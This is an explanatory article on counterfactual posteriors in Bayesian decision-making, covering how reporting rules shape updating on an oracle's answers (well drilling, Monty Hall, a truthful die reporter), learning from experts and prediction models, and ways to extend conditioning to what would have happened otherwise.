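# Counterfactual posteriors over an oracle's outputs in Bayesian decision-making

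## Learning from what an oracle says

In Bayesian decision theory, a decision-maker assigns probabilities to what they do not know, revises them as evidence comes in, and picks the action whose outcomes look best on average. An oracle, in this setting, is a source that only answers questions about uncertain things. It may be a person, a machine or an imagined device in a thought experiment. Once the oracle has answered, the decision-maker uses the ordinary rules of probability to work out what is now likely to be true. Some decisions also depend on what would have been true, or what the oracle would have answered, had something been different. A counterfactual posterior is the probability distribution over those alternatives, given the answer the oracle actually gave. It builds on ordinary learning from an oracle, which is already easy to get wrong.

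### Priors, posteriors and expected utility

A farmer wonders whether there is water under a field. The presence of water is a random quantity, which means anything whose value the decision-maker is unsure of. Geology fixed that value long ago, so "random" describes only the farmer's uncertainty. The actual value, water or no water, is called the realised value. The farmer's probabilities before any new evidence make up the prior. Suppose that one well in five in the district strikes water, so the farmer's prior for water is 0.2.

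The conditional probability of S given T is P(S and T) / P(T), the share of T's probability on which S also holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the rule for learning from new evidence. Someone who becomes certain of E, where E is all of their new evidence, should change their probability for any statement S to their old probability of S given E. This step is called conditioning, and the resulting distribution is the posterior. Many mistakes about oracles come from overlooking the requirement that E be all of the new evidence.

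Probabilities guide action through expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines as an average of the utilities of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. According to the theory, one should choose the act with the highest expected utility. Suppose drilling reduces the farmer's utility by 40 and finding water adds 100. On the prior alone, drilling has an expected utility of 0.2 × 100 − 40 = −20, and leaving the field alone has an expected utility of 0, so the farmer should leave it alone. Drilling becomes the better choice once the probability of water exceeds 0.4.

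### The report and the fact

Now the farmer asks a yes-or-no oracle whether there is water, and it says yes. The oracle is right nine times in ten, both when there is water and when there is none.

Picture a thousand such fields. Two hundred have water, and the oracle says yes about 180 of them. Eight hundred are dry, and it wrongly says yes about 80 of those. Of the 260 fields that get a yes, 180 have water:

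P(water | "yes") = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

The probability of water, 0.69, is lower than 0.9 because dry fields are so common that even a small error rate produces many false alarms. It is still well above the break-even point, and drilling now has an expected utility of about 29. If the oracle had said no, the probability of water would have dropped to 0.02 / 0.74, or just under 3 per cent.

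The farmer learned only the report, that the oracle said there was water. Conditioning on the fact, that there is water, would make the farmer certain of it. People are unlikely to confuse the two when the oracle is fallible, but it is easier to overlook how much the posterior depends on answers the oracle did not give. The reporting rule specifies what the oracle would say in each possible state of the world, or with what probability it would say it. The table keeps the oracle's accuracy on wet fields at 0.9 and varies only its behaviour on dry ones.

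| Chance of "yes" if there is water | Chance of "yes" if the field is dry | Probability of water after a "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.20 |

The farmer hears the same answer in every row, but should drill in the top two rows and not in the bottom two. If an oracle says yes as often about dry fields as about wet ones, its answer does not change the farmer's prior, however often it is right about wet fields.

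Here, "would have said" refers only to a conditional probability, the chance that the oracle says yes when a field is dry. The farmer could estimate it by collecting dry fields and counting how often the oracle says yes. The calculation doesn't require a view about what the oracle would have said about this particular field if the water had not been there.

### True reports and the rule behind them

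The reporting rule matters even when the oracle never errs. *Robust Probability Updating* (van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues, 2015) gives a simple example. Someone throws a fair die out of sight and truthfully says that the result is in the set {1, 2, 3, 4}. Conditioning on this fact alone spreads the probability evenly over the four numbers, so a 3 has probability 1/4.

Suppose, though, that the speaker can give only two reports, {1, 2, 3, 4} or {3, 4, 5, 6}, and picks between them at random when the result belongs to both. In 6,000 throws, a 3 turns up about 1,000 times, and the speaker reports {1, 2, 3, 4} for about 500 of those. The speaker gives that report about 3,000 times in total, so after hearing it, the probability of a 3 is 500 / 3,000, or 1/6. By the same count, the probability of a 1 is 1/3. The report is true, but the listener learns more from it than that the result lies in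 {1, 2, 3, 4}, because the speaker always gives this report after a 1 and only half the time after a 3.

The Monty Hall puzzle has the same structure. A car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. A contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3, shows a goat and offers the contestant a switch to door 2. In *Parade* magazine in 1990, Marilyn vos Savant advised switching, arguing that it wins two times in three. Gillman objected soon afterwards that the puzzle as usually told leaves out the host's tactics, and that the contestant cannot work out the odds without them. *Monty Hall problem revisited once more* (Coutinho, Massad and Oliveira, 2018) reviews this objection.

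The host has a choice only when the car is behind door 1. Let q be the chance that he then opens door 3. The prior puts 1/3 on each door, and the probability that he opens door 3 splits up as follows:

- car behind door 1: he opens door 3 with probability q, which contributes q/3;
- car behind door 2: he must open door 3, which contributes 1/3;
- car behind door 3: he never opens it, which contributes nothing.

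The posterior probability of door 2 is therefore (1/3) / (q/3 + 1/3) = 1/(1 + q). If the host has no preference, q = 1/2 and switching wins with probability 2/3. If he opens door 3 whenever he can, q = 1 and the probability is 1/2. If he avoids door 3 whenever he can, q = 0, and when he opens it the car must be behind door 2. Conditioning only on the fact that the car is not behind door 3 gives 1/2, which is correct only when q = 1.

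One reason so many people defend 2/3 without mentioning q is that there are two questions, which *The Three Doors Problem...-s* (2010) treats separately: how often a policy of switching wins overall, and how likely the car is to be behind door 2 given that the host opened door 3. The host opens door 3 with probability (1 + q)/3, in which case switching wins with probability 1/(1 + q). He opens door 2 with probability (2 − q)/3, in which case switching wins with probability 1/(2 − q). Multiplying each pair of probabilities and adding the results gives 2/3 for any q. Coutinho and colleagues get the same figure by noting that, over a long series of games, a switcher loses only when the first pick was right, which happens a third of the time whatever the host prefers.

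In the standard game the contestant can ignore the value of q, because switching wins with probability 1/(1 + q), which is never below 1/2. But if the host charges a quarter of the car's value for a switch, switching is better than staying only when q is below 3/5. The contestant should then pay to switch if the host is impartial (q = 1/2) but stay if q = 1, even though the host has opened the same door in both cases.

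### When the bare fact is enough

Working out a full reporting rule is tedious, but a decision-maker can sometimes skip it. Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, compare two ways of setting up a problem. The "naive space" lists only the possible facts, such as the three places where the car might be. The "sophisticated space" lists each fact together with each thing the source might say about it. Conditioning in the sophisticated space gives the right answer. Conditioning in the naive space gives the same answer under a condition that statisticians call coarsening at random, which requires that the probability of getting each possible report U be the same in every state where U is true, ignoring states with probability zero.

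The reason is a cancellation. For any state w in which U is true,

P(w | told U) = P(w) × P(told U | w) / Σ P(v) × P(told U | v),

where the sum runs over all the states v in which U is true. If P(told U | v) is the same number for all of them, that number divides out, and what remains is P(w)/P(U), the answer from the bare fact.

The die fails the test, because a 1 always leads to the report {1, 2, 3, 4} and a 3 leads to it half the time. In the Monty Hall game, the condition for the report "not door 3" is q = 1 and the condition for "not door 2" is q = 0, so no host can satisfy both. Grünwald and Halpern work through an older puzzle with the same structure. Two of three prisoners, a, b and c, will die, and a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die. If a knows that this jailer never says "c" when he can avoid it, then on hearing "c", a can conclude that b will be spared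 and a will die. The fact that c will die would not by itself settle whether a or b is spared.

Grünwald and Halpern prove that the condition holds for every prior and every truthful reporting rule only when no two possible reports can be true together. But the possible answers to a precise question usually meet this requirement. For example, if the contestant, rather than the host, picks door 3 and asks whether the car is there, a truthful oracle can only say yes or no. If it says no, doors 1 and 2 each have probability 1/2, although the same even odds were wrong when the host chose the door.

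Conditioning on the bare fact can also work when the possible reports overlap. Grünwald and Halpern describe a process in which chance picks one of several sensors, the sensor divides the possible states into non-overlapping groups, and the decision-maker learns which group contains the true state. Groups from different sensors may overlap, but conditioning on the bare fact still gives the right posterior because the choice of sensor doesn't depend on the state. It fails in Monty Hall because the host looks behind the doors before deciding what to reveal. An oracle that is free to mention whatever it finds worth mentioning creates the same problem, even if it is always truthful.

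A decision-maker cannot usually check the condition by collecting reports. Gill, van der Laan and Robins proved in 1997 that any pattern of reports is compatible with some reporting rule that meets the condition. Grünwald and Halpern qualify this result by noting that such a rule may exist only if the decision-maker gives probability zero to states they had considered possible. Rejecting the condition on that ground relies on prior beliefs about the world, because the reports alone cannot rule it out.

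### When nobody knows the rule

A Bayesian contestant who does not know the host's q can treat it as a random quantity and use its average under their prior. If they have no reason to think that the host favours either door, that average is 1/2 and the answer is again 2/3.

Van Ommen and colleagues instead imagine a contest in which the source picks its reporting rule to make the listener's predictions as bad as possible, and they look for the prediction that does best in that worst case. For Monty Hall, under two standard ways of scoring a probabilistic prediction, it is 1/3 on the contestant's own door and 2/3 on the other. For the die, it is 1/3 each on 1 and 2 and 1/6 each on 3 and 4. They grant that sources that try to be uninformative are rare in practice. But the method caps the expected loss under any reporting rule, and in simple cases it gives the same numbers as the prior a Bayesian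 would be tempted to adopt. It seems a sensible fallback for someone who knows nothing about the source, but someone who knows a good deal would waste that knowledge by using it.

The problem is harder when one cannot list what the source might have said. Grünwald and Halpern discuss a puzzle of van Fraassen's in which a soldier, Judy Benjamin, is lost in a region that is half Red territory and half Blue. Before her radio dies, headquarters tells her that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in one particular part of it. To condition properly, she would need probabilities for every message headquarters could have sent, and she could hardly have listed those messages before hearing this one.

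Problems like these lead Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, to blame conditioning itself. In his example, Al, Betty and Cleo each toss a coin, and an onlooker has bet that all three land heads. The onlooker then learns that at least one of Al's and Betty's coins landed heads. If the onlooker learns this from a sign arranged in advance to appear whenever those two coins are not both tails, the chance that both are heads is 1/3 and the chance of winning the bet is 1/6. If instead the onlooker sees one of the two coins land heads, without knowing whose it is, while the other is still in the air, the chance that both are heads is 1/2 and the chance of winning is 1/4. Yablo argues that the onlooker learns the same fact either way, so a rule that depends only on that fact cannot give the right probabilities in both cases. He proposes a rule that also takes account of what makes the fact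 true.

The orthodox reply is that the onlookers have different evidence, since one saw a sign and the other saw a coin, and that each should condition on all of it. Yablo grants that nothing is definitively wrong with this but doubts that people can do it. For oracles, the orthodox reply looks like the better one, because one can write the reporting rule into the model. Van Ommen and colleagues say much the same about their die, where the error comes from conditioning in too small a space and disappears in the larger one. Yablo's practical worry still applies, however, because a decision-maker who cannot state the rule cannot condition on it.

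### Experts and prediction models as sources

Two recent papers show what a reporting rule looks like when the source is a skilled agent or a trained model.

*Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert* (Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner who chooses among options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler facing slot machines. An expert who knows the payoffs always takes the best option. The learner sees what the expert wins but not which option the expert chose. The learner has a prior over θ, a full description of the payoffs, and multiplies the prior for each θ by the probability of the expert's winnings under the option that would be best if θ were true. This second factor is a reporting rule, which gives what the expert would have won under each θ.

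Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that if the best option's payoffs have the same distribution in every possible world, the expert's data leave the learner's posterior unchanged. For example, suppose machine A pays out nine times in ten and machine B once in ten in one possible world, and the reverse is true in the other. An expert who always plays the better machine wins nine times in ten in both worlds, so watching those wins, however many there are, teaches the learner nothing about which machine to play. If B instead paid out only six times in ten in the second world, it would still be the better machine there, but nine wins in ten plays would be nearly ten times as probable in the first world as in the second.

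Their main theorem puts a figure on the help that an expert can give. Regret is the reward that a learner forgoes by not taking the best option from the start. For a learner who tries each option with the probability that it is the best one (a method known as Thompson sampling), the expected regret over T rounds is at most

C × √(T × (H − I)),

where C is a constant that depends on the problem, H is the entropy of the best option, a measure of how unsure the learner is at the outset about which option is best, and I is the amount by which the expert's data reduce that uncertainty on average. Without an expert, I is zero. This is a ceiling on regret and no promise about any single run, but the simulations bear out the pattern. With 500 possible worlds that merely shuffled the same payoffs among the options, pretraining on expert data brought no improvement, and a learner who used nothing but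 expert data never learned at all. When the payoffs differed from world to world, 2,000 observations of the expert brought regret almost to zero from the first round.

All of that assumes that the expert always takes the best option. If the expert sometimes makes mistakes, the learner may still reach the truth, but more slowly. If someone manipulates the expert's results to deceive the learner, then past some point a trusting learner becomes "confidently wrong", and more data only reinforce the error. Jarne Ornia and colleagues suggest holding beliefs about both the expert's policy and the payoffs, and updating them together. This remedy is limited by their assumption that the expert can choose options badly but cannot invent results.

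In *2-Step Agent*, Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues (2026) consider models that predict outcomes from past cases, which many professionals already consult. In their example, a doctor learns from such a model that a cancer patient has two months to live. If the patients in the training data had received minimal treatment, heavy treatment might extend this patient's life. If they had received the heaviest treatment, palliative care is the kinder choice. The same prediction therefore supports opposite actions, depending on how the doctor believes it came about.

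In the paper's simulations the doctor sees neither the training data nor the model's internals, only its prediction for a new patient and some documentation. The doctor first updates, in Bayesian fashion, on what the prediction reveals about past treatment and about the treatment's effect, and then chooses a dose. The central simulation sets survival in months at 12, minus a tenth of the patient's weight, plus the treatment's effect per unit times the dose, plus some noise. Consider a patient who weighs 80 kilos and for whom the model predicts 16 months. Weight and baseline account for 4 of those months, so treatment must account for the other 12. A doctor who correctly believes that such patients used to receive 12 units concludes that each unit adds a month. Going from 10 units to 20 then adds ten months, well above the five that the simulated doctor demands before giving the higher dose.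 A doctor who was certain that past patients received 30 units would conclude that each unit adds only 0.4 of a month, expect four extra months, and withhold a dose that would have added ten. (The simulated doctors hold their beliefs less rigidly than this, and so revise their view of past treatment as well as their view of the drug.)

Nyberg and colleagues vary one of a doctor's beliefs at a time and compare patient outcomes with those of a doctor who has no model to consult. When the doctor is wrong only about the drug's effect, the prediction corrects the error and patients do better. But when the doctor is wrong about past treatment, consulting the model can leave patients worse off, even though the model is sound and the doctor reasons perfectly. Errors about other influences on the outcome change decisions only when they are very large. The evidence is limited because the data are synthetic,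 the relationships are linear, the doctor updates only once, and real doctors are not perfect Bayesians. Still, perfect reasoning is the assumption most favourable to the doctor, so the harm comes from a mistaken belief about the reporting rule rather than from poor reasoning.

Better documentation would reduce doubt about an oracle's reliability. Suppose there is no doubt left: the oracle never errs, and everyone knows exactly how it arrives at its answers. A patient has taken the lower of two doses, and the oracle reports that she lived for six months. The posterior for her survival then puts probability 1 on six months, and further evidence about the oracle could not improve it. Her doctor may still want to know how long she would have lived on the higher dose, and the posterior for her actual survival does not settle that.

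## The realised value and the values it might have had

X is the patient's survival in months on the lower dose, and X* is the number of months she would have lived on the higher dose. The oracle has established that X is six. Nobody will observe X*, because she cannot undergo both treatments.

### A second variable

In general, let X be a random quantity, x its realised value, and X* the value that X would have taken had some stated thing been different. The counterfactual posterior is the distribution

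P(X* = x* | X = x)

over all the values x* that X* might have. What actually happened stands to the right of the bar, and the imagined alternative to the left. Given that X is six, the probability that X is anything else is zero. The probability that X* is something other than six, given that X is six, can lie anywhere from zero to one.

The starred quantity can also be the oracle's own answer, if the question is what the oracle would have said in other circumstances. And if the oracle is fallible, the decision-maker has only its report r to go on, and must average over what the fact may be:

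P(X* | report r) = Σ P(X* | X = x, report r) × P(X = x | report r),

where the sum runs over the possible values x.

A counterfactual value is defined only relative to a stated change. "How long would she have lived?" has no answer until someone names the dose, and even a change that sounds precise can leave much unspecified.

### A coin that landed heads

A woman tosses a coin whose bias θ, the long-run share of heads, is unknown. The prior over θ is uniform from 0 to 1. An oracle that never errs reports that the coin landed heads.

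Before the report, the probability of heads on the first toss was the average of θ, which is 1/2. Statisticians call this the prior predictive probability. After the report, the probability that the first toss was heads is 1. The probability of heads on the next toss rises from 1/2 to 2/3, because one head is some evidence that the coin favours heads. To get 2/3, we divide the chance of two heads in a row, which is the average of θ², or 1/3, by the 1/2 chance of heads on the first toss.

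Now suppose she doesn't toss the coin again, and we ask how it would have landed if she had. Besides the bias θ, a toss depends on chance factors such as the force of the flick. We can represent these factors by a single number U, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, with the coin landing heads whenever U is below θ. The imagined toss has a 2/3 probability of landing heads if U is drawn afresh, but it must land heads again if U is the same as in the actual toss.

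| Question about the coin | Probability of heads |
|---|---|
| How did it land? | 1 |
| How would one have expected it to land before the report? | 1/2 |
| How will the next toss land? | 2/3 |
| How would it have landed, tossed again with fresh chance factors? | 2/3 |
| How would it have landed, tossed again with the same chance factors? | 1 |

The next toss and the imagined toss with fresh chance factors have the same probability because both keep the coin's bias but not the earlier chance factors. The forecast can be checked only against the next toss.

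There are also answers in between. In *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022) link the actual world to the imagined one with a probability distribution, which gives the chance of each set of background factors in the imagined world given the factors in the actual one. One option they mention is to ignore the actual world and draw all the factors afresh from the prior. For the coin, that means redrawing the bias as well, so the probability of heads returns to 1/2, its value before the oracle's output. They also discuss a model by Lucas and Kemp in which a "stability" setting s runs from 0, where the two worlds are independent, to 1, where they share every background factor. If one keeps the bias and applies s only to the chance factors, the probability of heads is s + (1 − s) × 2/3, which is 5/6 when s = 1/2.

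Ordinary English does not settle which imagined toss a counterfactual question refers to. Von Kügelgen and colleagues review psychological research which found that people use the context and exact wording to infer how an imagined change most likely came about. Most people leave earlier events as they were when asked about the effects of the change, but are more willing to revise them when asked about its causes. A decision-maker who wants a number therefore has to specify the toss, and in the coin example this choice changes the answer from 2/3 to certainty.

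*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) uses the probability that a different action would have led to a different outcome, given the action and outcome that actually occurred. Without that action and outcome in the evidence, this probability reduces to an ordinary forecast of what the different action would lead to. For the coin, that forecast is 1/2 however one treats the chance factors. The answers 2/3 and 1 differ only because the actual result is in the evidence.

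### Other meanings of the phrase

The term "counterfactual posterior" has more than one meaning in the literature. Von Kügelgen and colleagues use it for the distribution of the hidden background factors in the imagined world, given both what happened and what one supposes was different. They then use this distribution to compute the distribution of the quantity of interest. *Transporting the Past* (2026) reserves "factual posterior" for the distribution of the background factors given the actual observations alone.

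Other papers use similar terms for less closely related distributions. In *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), the posterior ranges over explanations of a prediction model's output, such as the changes to an applicant's data that would have turned a refusal into an approval. This distribution would stay spread out even if one knew the model perfectly, because many different changes might produce the same result. The distribution of X*, by contrast, measures ignorance about one case. Steiner and Steel, in *Inference on counterfactual distributions using martingale posteriors*, estimate the full distribution of outcomes under another treatment and use a posterior to express their uncertainty about it. The doctor could know that outcome distribution exactly, including the share of patients who die in each month on the higher dose, and still not know what would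 have happened to this patient.

In a related notion from *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (2013), a player "counterfactually believes" something if the player is sure it would hold even if they switched strategies. The most closely related concept is probably the "posterior causal effect" in *Prospective and retrospective causal inferences based on the potential outcome framework* (2024), which is used to judge what caused the outcome of a case from the evidence in that case.

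### An argument that updating needs an extension

Even a good Bayesian arguably needs something beyond Bayes' rule here, although the rule is supposed to cover all learning from evidence.

1. Once a decision-maker has conditioned on X = x, every other value of X has probability zero, and conditioning on an event of probability zero is undefined.
2. The probability distribution of the observed quantities fits many different joint distributions of X and X*.
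3. Some questions have different answers depending on which joint distribution is the right one.

If all this is true, no one can answer those questions using only the distribution of the observed quantities and conditioning.

A guessing game shows that the observed quantities may not determine what would have happened otherwise. You guess heads, a fair coin lands tails, and you miss a prize. If you had guessed tails, the coin would presumably still have landed tails, and you would have won. This assumes that changing your guess would not have changed the coin's result.

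But the game also has a third quantity, "coin XOR guess" (XOR is short for "exclusive or"), which is true when the coin and the guess differ. In the actual game they differ. If you change the guess and hold this quantity fixed, the coin must still differ from the guess. So had you guessed tails, the coin would have landed heads and you would have lost anyway.

The second answer is silly, but you can't tell that from the probabilities, because the coin and "coin XOR guess" are interchangeable in them. The coin is independent of the guess and, because the coin is fair, so is "coin XOR guess". Anyone who knows the guess can work out either one from the other.

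A thin counterfactual for the coin and the guess can be built from any quantity C that is independent of the guess and that, together with the guess, carries exactly the same information as the coin and the guess do. We hold C fixed, change the guess, and work out what the coin would be. Both C = coin and C = "coin XOR guess" meet the definition. A thick counterfactual is a notion that also determines which thin counterfactual is right.

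The games can also be a mixture, in which a fraction m are rigged so that a hidden fair draw decides beforehand whether the coin will match the guess, and the rest use an honest coin. In both kinds of game, every combination of guess and coin comes up a quarter of the time when players guess at random, so losing with heads is no evidence about which kind you played. The probability that you would have won by guessing tails is then 1 − m, which can be anything from 0 to 1. *Quantum oracles give an advantage for identifying classical counterfactuals* (2025) works through a similar case, a process whose input and output are each 0 or 1. When a 0 goes in and a 0 comes out, the process may copy its input or may always give 0. These two possibilities give different outputs for an input of 1, so the probability that a 1 would have produced a 1 depends on how much weight each has.

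Whether your guess made you lose the prize depends on whether the game was honest or rigged, so anyone who blames the guess needs a view about m.

### How well the premises hold

The premise about zero probabilities is mathematically sound. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, encounters the problem when comparing the decision someone will make with the alternatives. If a reasoner is certain of the decision, the expected reward from any other decision is undefined, and the comparison is "nonsensical". The problem also applies to continuous quantities. Statisticians condition on exact measurements that have probability zero by relying on the probability spread over neighbouring values, but an infallible report leaves no such spread.

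Hoang's remedy is to consider only reasoners with "imperfect knowledge", who give every possible value a positive probability. This is reasonable for a future decision because, as Hoang points out, even someone who has closely inspected a decision procedure cannot be sure it will not change slightly before it runs. But this remedy does not help someone who knows their oracle never errs.

With a fallible oracle the condition holds, and conditioning on the other value gives a valid answer, but not to the counterfactual question. The farmer's oracle has said that there is water. If the farmer conditions on both that report and the field being dry, the report stays fixed and the farmer concludes that the oracle made a mistake. If the farmer instead asks what the oracle would have said had the field been dry, the report can change, and the farmer will usually expect the oracle to have said no.

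One could instead use the probabilities from a time when the value was still open. Hoang discusses the claim that pandemic lockdowns were the right decision. This claim compares expected welfare with and without a lockdown, and Hoang adds that both expectations should use the data available when the decision was made. This makes the probabilities of the unrealised values positive again, but it discards whatever has since been learned from the outcome. For the coin, it means returning to 1/2 and ignoring the report of heads.

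The premise that the observed distribution leaves the joint distribution open needs some care, because other evidence can also bear on the joint distribution. In an example from Ortega (2015), in *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality*, an extraterrestrial visitor finds that weather and barometer readings are correlated and gives equal probability to the hypotheses that the weather controls the barometer and that the barometer controls the weather. Both hypotheses predict the same observations, so observation alone can't distinguish them. The visitor then sets the barometer by hand to a reading that goes with sunshine three times in four, and it rains. The probability of rain was 1/4 if the barometer controls the weather, but 1/2 if the weather controls the barometer, because setting the barometer would then have no effect on the weather. The rain therefore raises the probability that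 the weather controls the barometer to 2/3.

An experiment like this can't distinguish an honest guessing game from a rigged one. Even if an experimenter dictated every guess, the coin would still land heads half the time in both. People know that "coin XOR guess" is the wrong thing to hold fixed because they know how coins work, and the order of events may be enough to show it. If the coin had landed under a cup a minute before you guessed, your words could not have turned it over, though your breath could conceivably have affected a coin still in the air. So the premise is true, but it concerns only what follows from the probabilities, and people often know more than that.

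Whether any real question depends on the joint distribution is disputed. Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that some consider statements about such pairs of values unscientific, and refer to the statistician Philip Dawid. Nobody can measure a patient's survival on both doses, so no data could show directly that a claim about the pair was wrong. A doctor who is only going to treat new patients can accept this, since she needs only a forecast for each dose to choose the next prescription. The objection is strong where the mechanism is obscure, as it is for most drugs, but it seems much weaker for the coin under the cup. Nobody has seen how the same coin lands under two different guesses, yet hardly anyone would doubt that it would have shown the same face.

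### Enlarging the model

If the argument succeeds, one response is that it shows only that the model was too small, not that Bayes' rule is at fault. *Untangling Sample and Population Level Estimands in Bayesian Causal Inference* (2025) takes this view for granted. It quotes the statistician Donald Rubin's description of Bayesian analysis as finding "the conditional distribution of unknowns given knowns", and it lists each subject's counterfactual outcome among the unknowns, which would make X* a piece of missing data.

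For the coin, the larger model has four states, one for each combination of the actual toss and the imagined one. The table gives their prior probabilities under the two readings.

| Actual toss, imagined toss | Fresh chance factors | Same chance factors |
|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| heads, tails | 1/6 | 0 |
| tails, heads | 1/6 | 0 |
| tails, tails | 1/3 | 1/2 |

When the oracle reports heads, the decision-maker strikes out the two rows that begin with tails and rescales the others. This is ordinary conditioning, and it gives 2/3 in one column and 1 in the other. It never involves conditioning on an event of probability zero, because the report directly rules out tails only for the actual toss, not for the imagined one. *MultiVerse* (2019) describes a method for computing answers of this kind using a "posterior world". The method uses the observations to infer what the world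 is probably like, stops treating the observed quantities as observed, and then forces the change, so an outcome that was certain given the observations can come out differently.

A theorem of Diaconis and Zabell, which Huttegger (2024) uses in *Superconditioning*, shows how widely this strategy applies. A shift from one set of probabilities, P, to another, P′, could have come from conditioning on some proposition in a larger model if and only if there is a number B such that P′(w) ≤ B × P(w) for every state w. The reasoner need not have words for that proposition. When there are finitely many states, the condition is that no state goes from zero probability to a positive one.

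If someone's model contains only the result of the toss, moving from even odds to 2/3 for heads and 1/3 for tails passes the test, with B = 4/3. But if this person has already heard the oracle and put probability 1 on heads, moving to 2/3 and 1/3 would require the probability of tails to rise from zero, and no larger model can represent that as learning. So the deflationary reply works only if X* is in the model as a separate quantity. Someone who has merged X* with X and then conditioned cannot get X* back by conditioning on anything else.

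Huttegger extends the theorem to a set of possible posteriors. Conditioning in a larger model can produce all of them if and only if the prior is a weighted average of them. This condition can rule out incoherent counterfactual posteriors. With fresh chance factors, the imagined toss has a 2/3 probability of heads after a report of heads and 1/3 after a report of tails, which average to the prior value of 1/2. With the same chance factors, the probabilities are 1 and 0, which also average to 1/2, so the condition doesn't determine which pair is right.

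The deflationary reply is right that conditioning is enough once the larger table exists, but data cannot supply the information that separates the table's columns. In most Bayesian problems a poor prior does limited harm, because enough data will correct it. But honest and rigged games give every result the same probability, so even after a million games, a player's opinion about m, the fraction of rigged games, is exactly what it was at the start. The missing information has to come from somewhere else, usually from a belief about what causes what. Because Pearl's operator for interventions depends on a causal model, Hoang does not count it as purely Bayesian. Whether to call the larger model an extension of Bayesianism or merely a use of it then looks like a question of terminology, as long as it is clear that the table did not come from the data.

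### Changing the rule

The alternative is to keep the smaller model and replace conditioning with something that still works for events of probability zero. The most direct way is to treat conditional probability as basic. In the usual theory, P(S | T) is a ratio, which is undefined when P(T) is zero. Popper functions instead start from conditional probabilities that obey their own axioms, so P(S | T) can have a value even then. The axioms keep these values consistent with one another, but the choice of values is mostly up to the user.

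The philosopher David Lewis proposed imaging, which *The Probability of a Possibility* (Boutilier, 1993) explains by contrasting it with conditioning. Both methods remove probability from the states in which a supposition A is false. Conditioning distributes it among all the states in which A is true, in proportion to their existing probabilities, whereas imaging moves each state's probability to the most similar state in which A is true.

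Suppose that half of all patients are severely ill, and that doctors give the higher dose to 80 per cent of severe cases and 20 per cent of mild ones. Conditioning on the higher dose raises the probability that a patient is severely ill from 0.5 to 0.8, which is correct for someone who has just learned that the patient received it. Imaging on the higher dose, with similarity taken to mean the same severity, leaves the probability of severe illness at 0.5, because it moves the probability on "mild, lower dose" to "mild, higher dose" without changing how ill anyone is. Imaging is better for predicting what would happen if everyone took the higher dose.

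Imaging also works when the supposition has probability zero. After the guessing game, all the probability is on the state in which you guessed heads and the coin landed tails. Imaging on a guess of tails moves it to the most similar state in which you guessed tails. Choosing between the thin counterfactuals therefore means choosing a measure of similarity. If the most similar state is the one with the same coin outcome, you would have won, and if it is the one with the same "coin XOR guess", you would have lost.

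Boutilier's own proposal gives every state a degree of possibility and a weight. The reasoner currently gives probability only to the states with the highest degree. To suppose something that contradicts those beliefs, the reasoner finds the most possible states in which it is true and divides all the probability among them in proportion to their weights. One intended use is fault diagnosis. Suppose an engineer is sure a machine is sound, then sees a reading that only a fault could explain. If single faults rank above double ones, and the three single faults that fit the reading have weights 2, 1 and 1, the most likely fault has a probability of 1/2. Boutilier proves that this "counterfactual probability" agrees with ordinary conditioning whenever the supposition has positive probability, and that the rule is also a generalised form of imaging, which others had thought irreconcilable with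 conditioning.

If no belief had probability 1, the engineer could always update by conditioning. Boutilier argues that certainty may still be worthwhile because ruling out unlikely possibilities makes reasoning much easier, even if the engineer occasionally has to revise a belief that had probability 1.

For an oracle's user, though, the ranking method has two drawbacks. First, it describes what one would believe on learning A, so it suits a person who has been told "heads" and later hears that it was tails after all. The doctor wants to know what would have happened if the patient had taken the higher dose, and does not expect to learn that the patient did. Second, the method does not determine how the rankings below the top should change when a report arrives, which Boutilier leaves as an open problem. A counterfactual posterior has to change with the report, as the coin's does when it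 rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Adding X* to the model handles this update automatically, which is a good reason to prefer the larger model where one can write it down.

### Choices as interventions

Ortega argues that conditioning on one's own choice can go wrong even when that choice has positive probability. In the example, urn A holds one white ball and three black ones, and urn B holds three white and one black. Urn A starts on the left, and someone then swaps the urns with probability 1/2. Next, a picker chooses an urn and draws a ball from it. The picker has instructions to choose the left urn with probability 3/4 if the urns are unswapped and 1/4 if they are swapped.

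Now suppose the swap is secret. The picker can do no better than average over the two cases and so choose left or right with equal probability. If the picker chooses left, conditioning on this choice, with the original instructions as the model, lowers the probability of a swap from 1/2 to 1/4. The picker seems to have learned something about the urns by choosing blindly between them, which, as Ortega says, "violates common sense".

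Ortega argues that adding a variable for whether the picker knows about the swap doesn't solve the problem, because the picker might not know the value of that variable either. That would require another variable for whether the picker knows the first one, and so on up an "infinite tower". Ortega prefers to treat the choice as an intervention. The picker assigns probability 1 to "left" whether or not the urns were swapped, leaves the probability of a swap at 1/2, and only then conditions on what follows. If the ball from the left urn is black, the probability of a swap falls to 1/4, because a black ball is three times as likely from urn A as from urn B. Ortega writes of the subject's actions that she "only learns from their effects".

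The mistake carries over to counterfactual questions. Suppose the picker has drawn a black ball from the left urn and asks how likely black would have been from the right one. With a 1/4 chance of a swap, the answer is 3/4 × 1/4 + 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8. A picker who had also counted the choice as evidence would put the chance of a swap at 1/10 and get 3/10.

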